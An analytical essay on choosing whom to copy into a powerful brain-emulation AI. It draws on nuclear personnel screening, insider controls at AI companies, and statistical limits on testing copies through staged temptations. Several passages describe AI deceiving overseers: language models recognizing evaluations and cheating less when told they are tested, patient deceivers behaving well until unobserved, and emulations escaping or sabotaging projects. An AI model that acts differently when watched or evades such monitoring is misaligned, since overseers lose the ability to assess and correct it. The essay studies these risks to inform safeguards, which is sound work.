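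The Air Force's decision makes sense by its own standards, because an officer who stops to question the president's state of mind might not turn the key in time. But Hering had noticed a gap in the program, which checks the people who carry out a launch order but not the president who gives it. In Richard Nixon's last days in office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House, which created a kind of two-person rule with no clear legal basis.

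People who argue for screening elected leaders point out that a guard at a missile base can lose his certification over heavy drinking, while a president who drinks just as heavily keeps the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Doctors can also detect some conditions, such as advanced dementia, more reliably than psychologists can predict misconduct. The Twenty-fifth Amendment lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet remove an incapacitated president from power, but they owe their positions to the president and may be slow to act.

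Opponents reply that voters, not examiners, should choose the president. Whoever appointed the examiners would gain a veto over elections, and someone would have to vet the examiners too. The tests are also too inaccurate for this purpose. A test with the same error rates as the polygraph example would reject about one in six fit candidates at the suspicious threshold and pass eight in ten unfit ones at the friendly threshold.

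A published medical examination would avoid part of this problem, since voters could judge the results themselves. For character, dividing the authority looks more promising than screening because it doesn't require predicting what a president will do. Some members of Congress have proposed requiring a declaration of war before a president can use nuclear weapons first. Critics worry that this would weaken the protection the United States offers its allies, or cause confusion in a crisis when minutes matter. Requiring the agreement of one other official would be quicker, but an official chosen by the president may not be independent enough to serve as a check.

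### AI companies

AI companies face a version of the same problem, since an employee with access to a powerful model could steal it or secretly tamper with it. Their disclosures mostly cover controls on access. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tightened its security in May 2025, it said that access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) needed two people's authorization. It also said that this level of security wasn't designed to stop the most sophisticated insiders. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which several leading companies signed, calls for background checks on people who could access the weights of unreleased models. Details of how companies carry out such checks, and counts of the people they have rejected or removed, are hard to find, so outsiders can't judge this screening even as roughly as Abrams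 could judge the PRP's.

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposes extending insider controls to AI models. He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, whether or not it is malicious. He says companies should therefore give each model an identity, limit what it can reach, log what it does and assume from the start that it is compromised. The controls must sit outside the model, where it can't tamper with them, and an authorized person should always be able to shut it down mid-task.

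Most of this is ordinary practice for human insiders, and it has the same weak points. Nadella wants different models to check one another's work, but warns that a company could end up with one opaque system monitoring another. Models trained on similar data may also share blind spots, so a second model could add much less protection than a second independent officer would. The proposal deliberately does not address how to make a model trustworthy. Nadella's ideal is a system that lets people "trust the model the least", which would reduce how much depends on the model's character. The same controls could apply to a copied human mind if whoever ran it kept them switched on. But someone still has to decide what the model may do and when to stop it, and a company would have to choose that person using its existing methods.

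## What would a person have to be like to be copied into a powerful AI?

The person who is copied doesn't have to meet as high a standard if there are controls outside the copy. If the copy can't reach anything important and someone can switch it off, choosing the wrong person is roughly as dangerous as hiring a bad employee. The choice matters far more if the copy becomes clever enough to get around its controls, or if its owner turns them off. The copy would then have more power than any missile officer or president has had, and only its own character would restrain it.

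### Who should go first?

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an uploaded copy of a person that makes itself more intelligent, with each version better than the last at designing the next. If this happened suddenly, a selfish person's copy could surpass everyone else, stop anyone else from uploading and remake the world to suit itself. Bostrom's later book on superintelligence is more hopeful about a related idea. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a blog post about the book, lists four ways to give a powerful AI acceptable motives, including "augmentation", which means starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a copy of a decent person, and making it smarter.

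Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, propose what amounts to a select-out test. They would screen the first candidates for malevolence, meaning very high levels of sadism, narcissism, psychopathy or manipulativeness. The first copies would probably have a lot of influence over the society that later copies live in, so a sadist among them could do lasting harm. They also cite a scenario by the economist Robin Hanson in which emulations dominate the economy because they outcompete biological people. If market demand determined the templates there, employers would favor people whose copies do profitable work. They would avoid thieves but have little reason to look for someone who is safe with absolute power.

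*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), a post on an AI safety forum, proposes aligning each AI to one particular person, ideally by copying that person. Its author doesn't believe there are "human values" that an AI could adopt. In the discussion below the post, *A world of competing human emulations...*, the author suggested a select-in test that would choose the first few batches of people for "philosophical competence", so that an early mistake about values doesn't become permanent. The author wants to copy more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone. If some of them turn out to be evil, the others would have to band together against them, as people do now.

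Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, replied that copying carefully selected people seemed "somewhat ok", but much scarier than the long pause in AI development he preferred, during which people would work out how to make reliable philosophical progress. He worried that power corrupts, and that minds might naturally end up with selfish values. He also expected many people to object that the candidates didn't represent them. For example, philosophically competent people are unusually likely to be atheists, while most of the world is religious.

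These proposals look for different things, and none of them covers everything a template would need.

### Good values when nobody can intervene

The person used as a template for a powerful AI must behave well without police, voters or friends' opinions to restrain them. Being human isn't enough. Roger Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading* that people confuse having human values with being aligned with other humans, which means wanting what is good for them. Stalin had human desires, and they were terrible for the people he ruled. Dearnaley cites the invention of locks as evidence that humans aren't reliably aligned with one another.

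By Dearnaley's standard, a well-aligned agent has no self-interested desires, which excludes even extremely good parents. This may be stricter than necessary. Someone who wants a comfortable life and time with friends could have both with a tiny share of the world's resources and leave the rest alone. The 2025 post includes a first-person claim to have mostly preferences of this kind, where each additional gain matters less. Dearnaley answers that people also want security, admiration, and for others to behave as they think right, and that wealth doesn't satisfy those wants. He's right about many people, so a selection process would have to find out what a candidate would still want after getting everything money can buy.

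The 2025 post argues that a typical copy would care at least a little about its original, and would protect that person if it came to control everything. This is plausible, but it reassures only the person who was copied. Everyone else needs evidence about how that person treats strangers.

Existing vetting provides very little of that evidence and may favor the wrong people. A standard psychopathy checklist has one group of items on cruelty, manipulation and lack of guilt, and another on impulsiveness, angry outbursts and lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people score high on the first group and low on the second. Unpaid debts, drunk driving and drug use, which are common in the files of people who lose their clearances, look much more like the second group, so a cruel person with excellent self-control could have a spotless record.

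Better evidence would come from people who were once in the candidate's power and couldn't complain, such as a child the candidate was guardian to or an elderly relative whose money the candidate managed. Investigators could talk to them years later, when they no longer depend on the candidate. Investigators could also look for good or bad acts that the candidate never expected anyone to discover. Even this evidence would fall short, because a guardian may behave well knowing that a social worker might check. Althaus and Baumann also warn that a manipulative person may have charmed or bribed former associates.

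### Stability when speed, isolation and abilities change

Salamon considered emulations that run a hundred or a thousand times faster than a biological brain. At a thousand times the speed, a copy would live through 80 years in about a month, and after six weeks or so it would be older than any human has ever been. Everything psychologists know about how character lasts comes from much shorter lives.

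The 2025 post accepts that running a copy 10,000 times faster than everything around it might drive it insane, but expects competent designers to avoid this. They can run it more slowly, although an institution with faster rivals might be reluctant to. Gradual drift is harder to avoid. The post predicts that a copy would tend to become less like its original over time, and would have to keep studying that person even to remember accurately what they want.

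Whether drift is bad depends on who judges it. In the discussion of the post, the author said that people usually endorse how their values change. Another participant objected that this is close to a tautology, because people judge the change by the values they ended up with. That objection seems right, since a copy that had become cruel might be happy about the change. The template could write down in advance which changes would be acceptable, but a strict list would also forbid moral learning.

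Added abilities might also change a copy's character. A comment in *Superintelligence 14 motivation selection methods*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, notes that brain injuries can alter character dramatically and suggests that enhancing a decent person's copy could do the same. The comparison is imperfect, since an injury destroys tissue and an enhancement adds something, but nobody understands brains well enough to be confident that they could raise a copy's intelligence without changing its values.

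Dark personality traits seem fairly stable over an ordinary life, according to research that Althaus and Baumann cite. Situations also matter, though, and nearly half of a screened group of officers at Malmstrom became involved in cheating. The closest existing measurements, of astronauts and Antarctic crews, cover months of isolation among colleagues. It would help to have records of how a candidate treated people before and after sudden, large changes, such as imprisonment, fame or inheriting a fortune. Someone who stayed much the same through all three would be a better candidate than someone who has had the same job and friends for thirty years. Still, none of those changes is much like losing one's body and thinking a thousand times faster, so tests of the copy itself might reveal more.

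### Sound judgment on new moral questions

A powerful copy would soon face unsettled questions that a kind and honest person might never have thought about. One is how many votes someone should get if they make a thousand copies of themselves. Dearnaley thinks the copies should share one vote. Another is whether to let people run emulations on private servers, where an owner could secretly torture them.

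Wei Dai worries that a copy could get such questions wrong in two ways. It might do something terrible with the resources of whole galaxies, or something harmless that wastes most of their potential. The 2025 post's author shares the first worry but cares less about the second, would accept losing 10 or 20 percent of the potential to survive, and doesn't believe that there are "correct" values. This disagreement is a problem for anyone designing a test, because grading a candidate's moral judgment by its conclusions requires a set of correct answers, and Wei Dai and the author might not agree that one could exist.

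Others would prefer a mind that doesn't look for original answers to such questions. Ernest Davis, in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), argues that it would be dangerous for an AI to look for a higher morality than ours, because it might conclude that humans are vermin. He suggests giving the AI a list of admirable dead people and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They have to be dead so that the AI can't manipulate their opinions.

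Davis wants to use admirable people as a standard, not to copy them. But if he is right, the best person to copy is probably someone conventional, and a test for philosophical originality would select for the trait he fears. His standard seems sensible as a minimum, since few admirable people have approved of exterminating humanity. It helps less with new questions. He says he would feel safer with the morality of 1700 than with an AI that works out its own, yet many admired people in 1700 saw nothing wrong with slavery.

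Existing systems mostly measure judgment on questions where the institution already knows the right answer. The nuclear program even treats independent moral judgment about a launch order as a defect. Examiners could instead grade how candidates think, by checking whether a candidate can state an opponent's view to the opponent's satisfaction, changes position when given a good argument, and prefers reversible actions when unsure. This is probably the best evidence available, but a clever and selfish person could learn to do all of it in front of examiners.

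### Willingness to give power back

Dearnaley writes that dictators "basically never retire", partly because they have made too many enemies to do so safely. He has wondered whether the world would be better off with a comfortable protection program for those ready to leave. This suggests that giving up power depends on circumstances as well as character. A copy might expect someone to switch it off once it stepped down, so a promise to keep it running could matter as much as the modesty of the person copied.

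The best evidence would be that a candidate once had power, could have kept it, and gave it up at some personal sacrifice. Few people have ever been in that position. Althaus and Baumann count King Juan Carlos I of Spain among the rulers who came to power in autocratic systems and used it relatively well. He inherited most of Franco's powers in 1975 and gave nearly all of them up under the constitution of 1978. Even such an impressive record leaves doubts about whether a candidate meets the other requirements. Juan Carlos left Spain in 2020 while prosecutors were investigating his finances, though they later closed the case without charging him.

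No existing vetting system measures willingness to give up power. A missile officer hands over to the next crew at the end of a shift, but has no practical way to refuse, so the handover doesn't show willingness. A template would also have to give power back to the right people, because one who surrendered it to whoever asked would be dangerous too. This requirement is in tension with the need for good moral judgment, since people with unusually good judgment have a stronger excuse for staying in charge.

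Wei Dai asked why the first batch of copies would upload anyone else once they had power. The 2025 post's author admitted they couldn't ensure this, but said that, if copied early, they would probably try to upload many "rationalists" next (members of the online community where the discussion took place) and would not rule alone. That answer may be sincere, but it would mostly reassure other members of the community.

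### Nobody has held the job

Suppose that one person in ten meets each of these four requirements, and that the requirements are independent of one another. About 800,000 people alive today would then meet all four. Good templates might therefore be fairly common, and the difficulty is identifying them.

Nobody has ever been copied into a transformative AI, so a test for choosing whom to copy can't be checked against past outcomes. Its validity is therefore unknown, which is worse than knowing that it's low, because an employer who knows that a test has a validity of 0.15 can at least calculate what it is worth.

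One person's record wouldn't be enough either. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 comparable people in the same position, with no failures. Absolute rulers are perhaps the nearest comparison. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had strong malevolent traits, though Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may notice such traits more in rulers who did great harm. Most absolute rulers also wanted power and fought for it, while an institution might choose to copy someone who never asked for it. Even if historians found 100 rulers who closely resembled the candidate and had all behaved well, the risk could still be as high as about 1 in 34.

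Brain scans have a milder form of the same problem. Althaus and Baumann hope for a measure of malevolence that people can't fake, such as signs of pleasure in the brain when someone watches another person suffer. To develop one, researchers need to study people they already know to be malevolent. Most of those available are diagnosed psychopaths, many of them in prison. A test based on these people could miss the ones who most need detecting, who have been careful enough to stay out of prison and avoid a diagnosis.

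Researchers could also use a substitute criterion, such as how well people treat their subordinates, and hope that it carries over to absolute power. This relies on two correlations. Call the correlation between the test and the substitute r₁, and the one between the substitute and conduct with absolute power r₂. The correlation between the test and conduct with absolute power must then lie within

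r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If both correlations are 0.7, far higher than integrity tests achieve, this range runs from −0.02 to 1, so the test could be anything from useless to perfect. Nobody can measure r₂ or check the natural guess, which is the product of the two correlations, 0.49.

### Who would judge the candidates?

Somebody also has to decide which qualities the person to be copied should have, because even a careful test would pick the wrong person if it tested for the wrong qualities. Wei Dai's point about atheists shows that even a neutral-sounding requirement can favor one side of an old argument. A government might well prefer someone loyal to it. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments could use a test of malevolence to brand their opponents as psychopaths.

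The judges would have their own interests, since they might have to live under the copy's decisions. They therefore need vetting, and so do the people who vet them. This regress is not hopeless, because a judge needs much less trust than the person being copied. Judges can work in a group, for a limited time, while outsiders check their reasons. An institution could publish the standard first, then draw twelve judges by lot from different countries and let any two of them block a candidate. Anyone trying to get a bad candidate through would then have to win over at least eleven judges.

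Two stubborn members of such a panel could block every candidate, or the panel might settle on someone so bland that nobody objects. Even twelve honest judges could apply a mistaken standard. And whoever builds the first working machine may not wait for a panel. The owners of an emulation project would physically control the equipment and have an obvious reason to choose one of themselves as the first template. Bostrom raised a similar worry about a small group that controls the first superintelligence and sets its goals to suit itself.

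### Is it enough to be safer than the alternative?

Some advocates of emulation would say that these requirements are too strict, because if somebody is about to build a transformative AI anyway, the person copied only has to be safer than that AI. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written discussion of a plan to produce human emulations before 2040, suggests that a copied human might plausibly have a better "alignment guarantee" than a language model. One participant added that when human minds go wrong, they usually go wrong in recognizably human ways. Salamon thought that having emulations first would probably improve humanity's chances, but left open whether it would be safer.

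Suppose the AI has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a copy of a carefully screened person has a 10 percent chance, and there is no third choice. Then it's right to choose the copy, even though nobody can certify the person and 10 percent is a thousand times the example limit of 1 in 10,000. Similarly, an emergency patient would accept a mediocre surgeon if no better one were available.

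However, the argument depends on estimates of both risks, and the missing criterion affects the estimate for the copy. Comparing the two risks does take less precision than certifying that a person is safe to copy. If the AI had a 90 percent chance of causing disaster, nearly anyone would be a safer template. But people who have thought about this disagree about which risk is larger. Dearnaley considers uploading without aligned AI much more dangerous than AI without uploading. He expects copies to race to improve themselves, with the winner dominating everyone else. This is a strong objection to creating competing copies, but it applies less to a single copy without rivals, though that copy would have nobody to restrain it.

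An indifferent AI might kill everyone, but a sadist's copy might keep people alive to hurt them. Althaus and Baumann think advanced technology could let such a person cause suffering on an unprecedented scale. A smaller chance of that could be worse than a larger chance of extinction, so a selection process should probably focus most on excluding cruel people, even if it lets through more people who are merely vain or selfish.

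There may also be a third choice. Governments could delay the AI, which both Wei Dai and the 2025 post's author would like, or an institution could copy several people instead of one. If eleven copies each had an independent 10 percent chance of being bad, the chance that most of them were bad would be about 1 in 3,400. But the risks wouldn't be independent if the same judges chose all eleven people by the same standard, and one bad copy that duplicated itself could soon outnumber the rest.

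Some opponents of emulation research accept that a finished emulation would be worth its risks. They object to the research itself, because it would produce partial models of the brain long before a complete one, and AI developers could use those to build more dangerous systems. Salamon had also noted that the inputs to emulation speed up brain-like AI. Let a be the risk from AI if nobody attempts emulation, a′ the risk from AI if the attempt fails, c the risk from a copy, and q the chance that the attempt succeeds in time. The attempt reduces the total risk only if

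q × c + (1 − q) × a′ < a

In the figures above, the risk from AI is 30 percent if nobody tries to make a copy. With a 20 percent chance of success, trying lowers the total risk only if the risk after a failure is below 35 percent. If it is 36 percent, the total risk is 30.8 percent, slightly worse than not trying. So the fact that a copy would be safer isn't enough to justify a project to make one.

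Defenders of some brain research reply that a wiring diagram alone would add little to what AI developers can already learn from published neuroscience. They think it might also help with safety by showing which circuits produce compassion. Others say AI companies are advancing so fast that a leak would hardly matter. If they're right, a′ is close to a, and the attempt looks better. But fast progress in AI also lowers q, because an emulation that arrives in the late 2040s can't replace an AI built in the 2030s.

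## Could copies be tested in ways a living person cannot?

Nobody can find 30,000 people who closely resemble one candidate, so nobody can use other people's conduct to show that the candidate's risk is below 1 in 10,000. A project with a working emulation of the candidate might solve this problem by making 30,000 copies of it, all with the same memories and character, and observing what they did. The copies would resemble the candidate far more closely than any group of living people could. Putting them in a situation that resembles real power would be harder than making them.

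### Shulman's proposal

Salamon's collaborator Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, sketched how this could work:

1. Scan a person, run the emulation, and save its state at one moment. Every copy that starts from this saved state begins with the same motives and loyalties.
2. Give the copies exhaustive psychological tests and put them in staged situations, for example ones that seem to offer a chance to betray their employer.
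3. Inspect the software while it runs, in case a copy's behavior hides its loyalties.
4. Keep a saved state whose copies pass, and use it to make the copies that will do the real work.
5. After a limited time, delete each working copy and start a fresh one from the same saved state, before experience changes its values.

The Air Force can't make a missile officer forget a test and then retake it with one detail changed. It also can't restore him every Monday to the state he was in when he passed.

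Shulman was writing mainly about what he called superorganisms, groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared aim. He expected them to outcompete ordinary workers. A government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with them, and they might enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Testing copies selects for whatever quality the tester wants, so a dictator could use it to find perfect henchmen. Shulman hoped that people would shape the first emulations "in benevolent directions, through careful selection, testing, and cultivation".

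The last step works smoothly only if the copies accept deletion. Shulman thought some people would, because they'd regard it as no worse than forgetting an evening. In a survey he cited, more than a third of philosophers leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer leaned toward the view that the person dies. A template would therefore need an unusual attitude to death as well as good character, and would have to keep that attitude after waking up as a copy with a week to live.

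The economist Robin Hanson was skeptical in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argued that copies adapted to different jobs may be impossible to merge, so a group that keeps restarting from one version would innovate much less. Extreme loyalty might also make copies less mentally agile. He thought property rights and contracts could achieve most of the same cooperation with fewer drawbacks, since a copy could agree to the terms of its life before that life began.

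Those objections are mainly about competition between large populations of emulations, and they matter less to an institution that wants one safe copy and can take its time. But Hanson also doubted that a large mind keeps its values separate from its other parts. If he's right, testers can't approve a copy's values once and then let it keep learning, because anything it learns might change its values.

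The first working emulations may also be poor copies. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, imagined early emulations that resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs and that developers have gradually altered to raise their productivity. A company that waited for something better could lose an enormous advantage to one that didn't. Shulman proposed putting the untrustworthy emulations to work on better ones, while humans supervised them to stop them escaping or sabotaging the project. Supervision would slow them down, but he thought they could still speed up the research a lot.

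This seems reasonable for work that people can check, such as a sharper method of scanning brain tissue. It's riskier for work on the tests themselves, because a hostile emulation that helped write a trustworthiness test could leave a gap for its successors to exploit. To notice the gap, the supervisors would need to be good enough at judging trustworthiness themselves.

### What repetition buys

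Suppose a copy has a chance p of doing something terrible in each trial. The chance that it gets through one trial is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n trials go well, the 95 percent upper limit on the risk is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

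n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report that an operation has never gone wrong. A surgeon with 300 clean operations can rule out a risk above 1 percent, but not a risk of half a percent. Lowering the upper limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 3/0.0001, or 30,000, clean trials. If one trial goes badly, the project needs about 47,000 in total to support the same limit.

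If an emulation ran a thousand times faster than a biological brain, a single machine could finish 30,000 trials, each lasting a week for the copy, in about seven months.

But the example limit was 1 in 10,000 over a career, not over a week. Testing that directly would take 30,000 trials of about 30 years each. That is 900,000 years of experience, which would take 900 of these machines a year to run. The project could instead run many more short trials and add up the weekly risks, but this works only if the risk is the same in week 1,000 as in week one, and it would miss a ruler who becomes cruel after ten years in office.

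Keeping a version that passes, as in the fourth step, can also mislead. Suppose a project tries 1,000 slightly different versions of a copy, each with a 2 percent risk of failing any one trial, and gives each version 300 trials. About two versions will get through all 300 by luck, and the rule will put their risk at no more than 1 percent. To avoid this, the project has to give the version it keeps a full new set of trials, in situations it hasn't used before.

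### Would the trials resemble real power?

The rule of 3/n assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the copy will face later. Nobody has ever held the position, so the testers would have to guess which situations to stage.

Testers could guess some of the temptations a person would face and stage them for a copy, such as an apparent chance to steal a fortune or read a rival's private messages. They could also make the trials harder than real life by choosing moments when the copy is tired, angry or flattered. Seeing how a copy behaves under 30,000 severe temptations would give much better evidence than watching it for 30,000 ordinary days, and no employer could arrange that many for a living person.

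Long-term power would be far harder to simulate. To find out how a copy would behave after ten years of ruling a country, the testers would need a simulated country full of people who obey, flatter and plot. The copy would notice if those people were crude simulations, but realistic ones might have minds of their own, and the testers would be subjecting them to a ruler whose character is still in doubt.

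Testers can also stage only the situations they think of. Suppose they leave out a kind of situation that one copy in 1,000 will eventually face, and the copy being tested would do something terrible in it. The risk that this copy will do something terrible is then at least 1 in 1,000, however many trials it has passed.

### When is a trial a new trial?

The derivation also assumes that the trials are independent. An emulation is software, so two copies that start from the same saved state and get the same input, including any random numbers, will behave identically. Running that trial 30,000 times gives no more evidence than running it once.

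Small variations help only if they could change the outcome. Suppose the testers write 300 situations and run 100 copies through each, with minor differences. Statisticians have a standard approximation for the number of independent trials this is worth:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of trials, m is the number of copies per situation, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of copies in the same situation. If every trial goes well, the upper limits are roughly these:

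| Correlation within a situation | Worth this many independent trials | Upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,750 | 1 in 920 |
| 0.5 | 590 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

Writing 30,000 different situations and using each once would be better, though situations from one team of writers will tend to leave out whatever that team overlooks. Using the same mind in every trial isn't a weakness, since that is the mind the institution wants to know about.

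### Would the copy believe it?

A copy that recognizes a staged situation may behave well only because it knows someone is watching. Current AI systems provide some evidence of how serious this problem could be.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to tell records of 413 tests from records of 333 real uses. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the polygraph committee's accuracy measure, where guessing scores 0.5. The committee found that polygraphs detect lies about as accurately. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. A model may also recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers six models, and in all of them researchers could partly separate test prompts from real ones using only the model's internal activity.

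A model can recognize a test without acting on that knowledge, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims should specify which of the two they measure. The evidence on behavior is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which a model behaved much the same whether or not it remarked on the test. But in a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 model cheated on one task 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent of the time when the prompt began by announcing a test of its behavior. The previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

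Anthropic's audits suggest that awareness of being tested is affecting more of what its models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit records for its Mythos 5.2 model, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But the company gave little or no estimate of how much the behavior changed, or in which direction.

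Language models learn from huge amounts of text, some of it about AI testing, and developers train them on many artificial tasks. A human template has had neither experience, but has agreed to be copied and probably knows why, so the copy would wake up expecting tests. It would also have a lifetime's knowledge of how the physical world looks and feels, and physical surroundings are harder to fake than a page of text.

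If a staged situation fools the copy only one time in a hundred, then about 300 of 30,000 trials show how it behaves when it thinks the stakes are real. If it behaves well in all 300, the testers can only put an upper limit of 1 in 100 on how often it would misbehave. They also wouldn't know how often they had fooled it.

A patient deceiver, who would behave perfectly until certain that nobody could intervene, would be worse still. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance, before any testing, that the candidate is one. Copies of a patient deceiver and of a good candidate would both pass every trial, so by Bayes' rule no number of clean trials can bring the chance below 1 percent, which is a hundred times the example limit. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue more generally, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, that anyone interpreting a run without failures should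 combine it with what they knew beforehand, because it's "better to be candid than conservative". For a candidate for great power, that knowledge includes the fact that some people are patient enough to behave well until nobody can stop them.

Suppose 30,000 copies face a staged chance to seize power and one faces a real chance. Any copy that knows this should think it is almost certainly in a test. Even a selfish copy then has a good reason to behave, so the test can't reliably measure character, though it may be useful as a safeguard. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, note that developers could deliberately keep an emulation unsure whether it was still in training. The safeguard would stop working if the copy saw something no tester could fake, or gained control of the machines it ran on.

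### Can inspectors read the software?

If a copy's behavior can't settle the matter, inspectors could look inside it. A brain scanner gives a blurred picture of a living person's brain, but inspectors could record every neuron in an emulation, pause it, and replay a decision with one thing changed.

AI researchers already have this kind of access to language models, and they still find the models hard to understand. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, long aimed to explain fully how they work. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had turned to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only a model's outputs may catch fewer problems. Anthropic now uses monitors based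 on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. In 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported that Google DeepMind's team had also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

The translation tools have had real successes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to put another's internal activity into words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from those words. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other means.

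It's hard to say how much of this would carry over to a brain. Both parts of that tool began as copies of the model under study, so they already shared its internal code and could write English. Nobody has an equivalent starting point for a brain, and neuroscientists don't know how a brain stores something like loyalty. But human brains resemble one another much more than they resemble a language model, so inspectors could develop a method on copies of many people whose histories they knew, and then apply it to the candidate.

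The inspectors might, for example, ask some copies to lie and see whether the method detected the lies, but lies told on request are as weak a test here as they were in the polygraph studies. They would need examples of people who really had planned to seize power and hidden it.

### From the person to the copy, and from the copy to its successors

The case for copying a decent person rests on that person's record, which is evidence about the copy only if the copy is faithful. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, worries that a tiny systematic error in how the software models serotonin, a chemical that brain cells use for signaling, could make the copy a psychopath.

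The error matters more because it is systematic. If the software gets each of a million synapses wrong by about 1 percent at random, the errors mostly cancel and the average is off by only about 0.001 percent. If it makes every synapse 1 percent too strong, the average is off by the full 1 percent. In both cases, each synapse could look accurate enough on its own. Testers can't require a copy to behave exactly like the original, because the brain is probably chaotic and even a good copy would soon do something slightly different.

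In a reply to Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that a simulation is good enough if an equally capable examiner finds it hard to tell from the original by its behavior. This test would catch a copy that had lost its sense of humor. It would be much less likely to catch one whose risk of doing something terrible had risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, because the examiner would have to put the living person through thousands of trials as well.

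Testing the copy directly avoids part of this problem, because the results apply to the copy even if the scan was flawed. But an institution that relies only on those tests loses much of its reason for starting with a decent person. If the scan changed the copy's character, the original person's forty years of good conduct can't make up for a weakness in the tests.

The results also apply only to the version that was tested. Making the copy more intelligent creates a new mind, which needs its own 30,000 trials, and the testers may not be able to fool it. Shulman warned that competition could push developers to accept changes that make emulations more productive but increase the risk of insanity or altered values. A developer under that pressure is unlikely to run a full set of trials after every upgrade.

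Regular resetting would limit gradual change, but it has drawbacks. A copy that returns to the same state every week can't learn from its mistakes. If someone finds an argument that corrupts it, the same argument will probably work again the following week, and on every other copy from the same saved state. A copy with a long project would also have to leave notes for its successors, and those could pass on a change of aims that the reset was meant to remove. Finally, resetting a copy may be impossible once it is powerful enough to refuse.

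### What would testers owe the copies?

If an emulation has experiences as a person does, then testing 30,000 copies means experimenting on 30,000 people. Bradley and Saad think a system requires moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own.

Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation called Emma, whom a company builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tricks her into thinking she has escaped, gives her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies, then erases her memory and adjusts her mind whenever she chooses badly. It also puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values hold. Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her, including destroying copies, causing suffering, deceiving her and watching her constantly. They think such wrongs would be hard to avoid, though they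 don't claim that ethical testing is impossible.

The tests that would reveal the most about character are often the cruelest. For example, a tester who wants to know whether a copy stays kind after losing everyone it loves has to make it believe it has lost them.

Consent would help, but Bradley and Saad see several obstacles in Emma's case. She can't agree to a process that begins before she exists. The testers have to withhold information she would need to give proper consent, and her mind changes so much that agreement at one stage doesn't guarantee agreement later. Consent is somewhat easier to get for a copy of one particular person, because that person could agree to unspecified deceptions before being copied, as volunteers in psychology experiments sometimes do, and the copy would remember having agreed.

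The copy would still have to live with a decision whose worst consequences the template may never experience. A copy that changes its mind should be able to stop, but the copies that quit might be the ones the testers most needed to observe. Fuller consent requires telling the copy more about the tests, which makes it less likely to believe a staged situation. Testers could erase its memory of agreeing, but then, as far as the copy knew, it would never have agreed to anything, and the testers would already have altered its mind.

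The harm of deletion is easier to reduce, because testers could instead pause and store copies, which would at least leave open the possibility of running them again. Bradley and Saad ask what would stop someone from eventually destroying the stored copies. They also doubt that a company could make up for mistreating its emulations by giving them pleasure, since later pleasure doesn't undo the earlier wrong, and pleasure for one copy doesn't compensate another that the company has already deleted.

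A developer might argue that untested emulations would be worse than the tests, or that a less scrupulous rival would get there first. Bradley and Saad answer that people have often invoked the greater good to excuse atrocities against outsiders, and that if every company fears a less scrupulous rival, that fear helps create the race. The developer's first argument is stronger for a template with great power than for Emma, whom the company built largely as cheap labor, because a bad choice could harm everyone alive. But it justifies only tests that would reduce the risk, and a copy that sees through a cruel test suffers without teaching the testers much. Bradley and Saad would delay building such systems until developers had resolved these problems.
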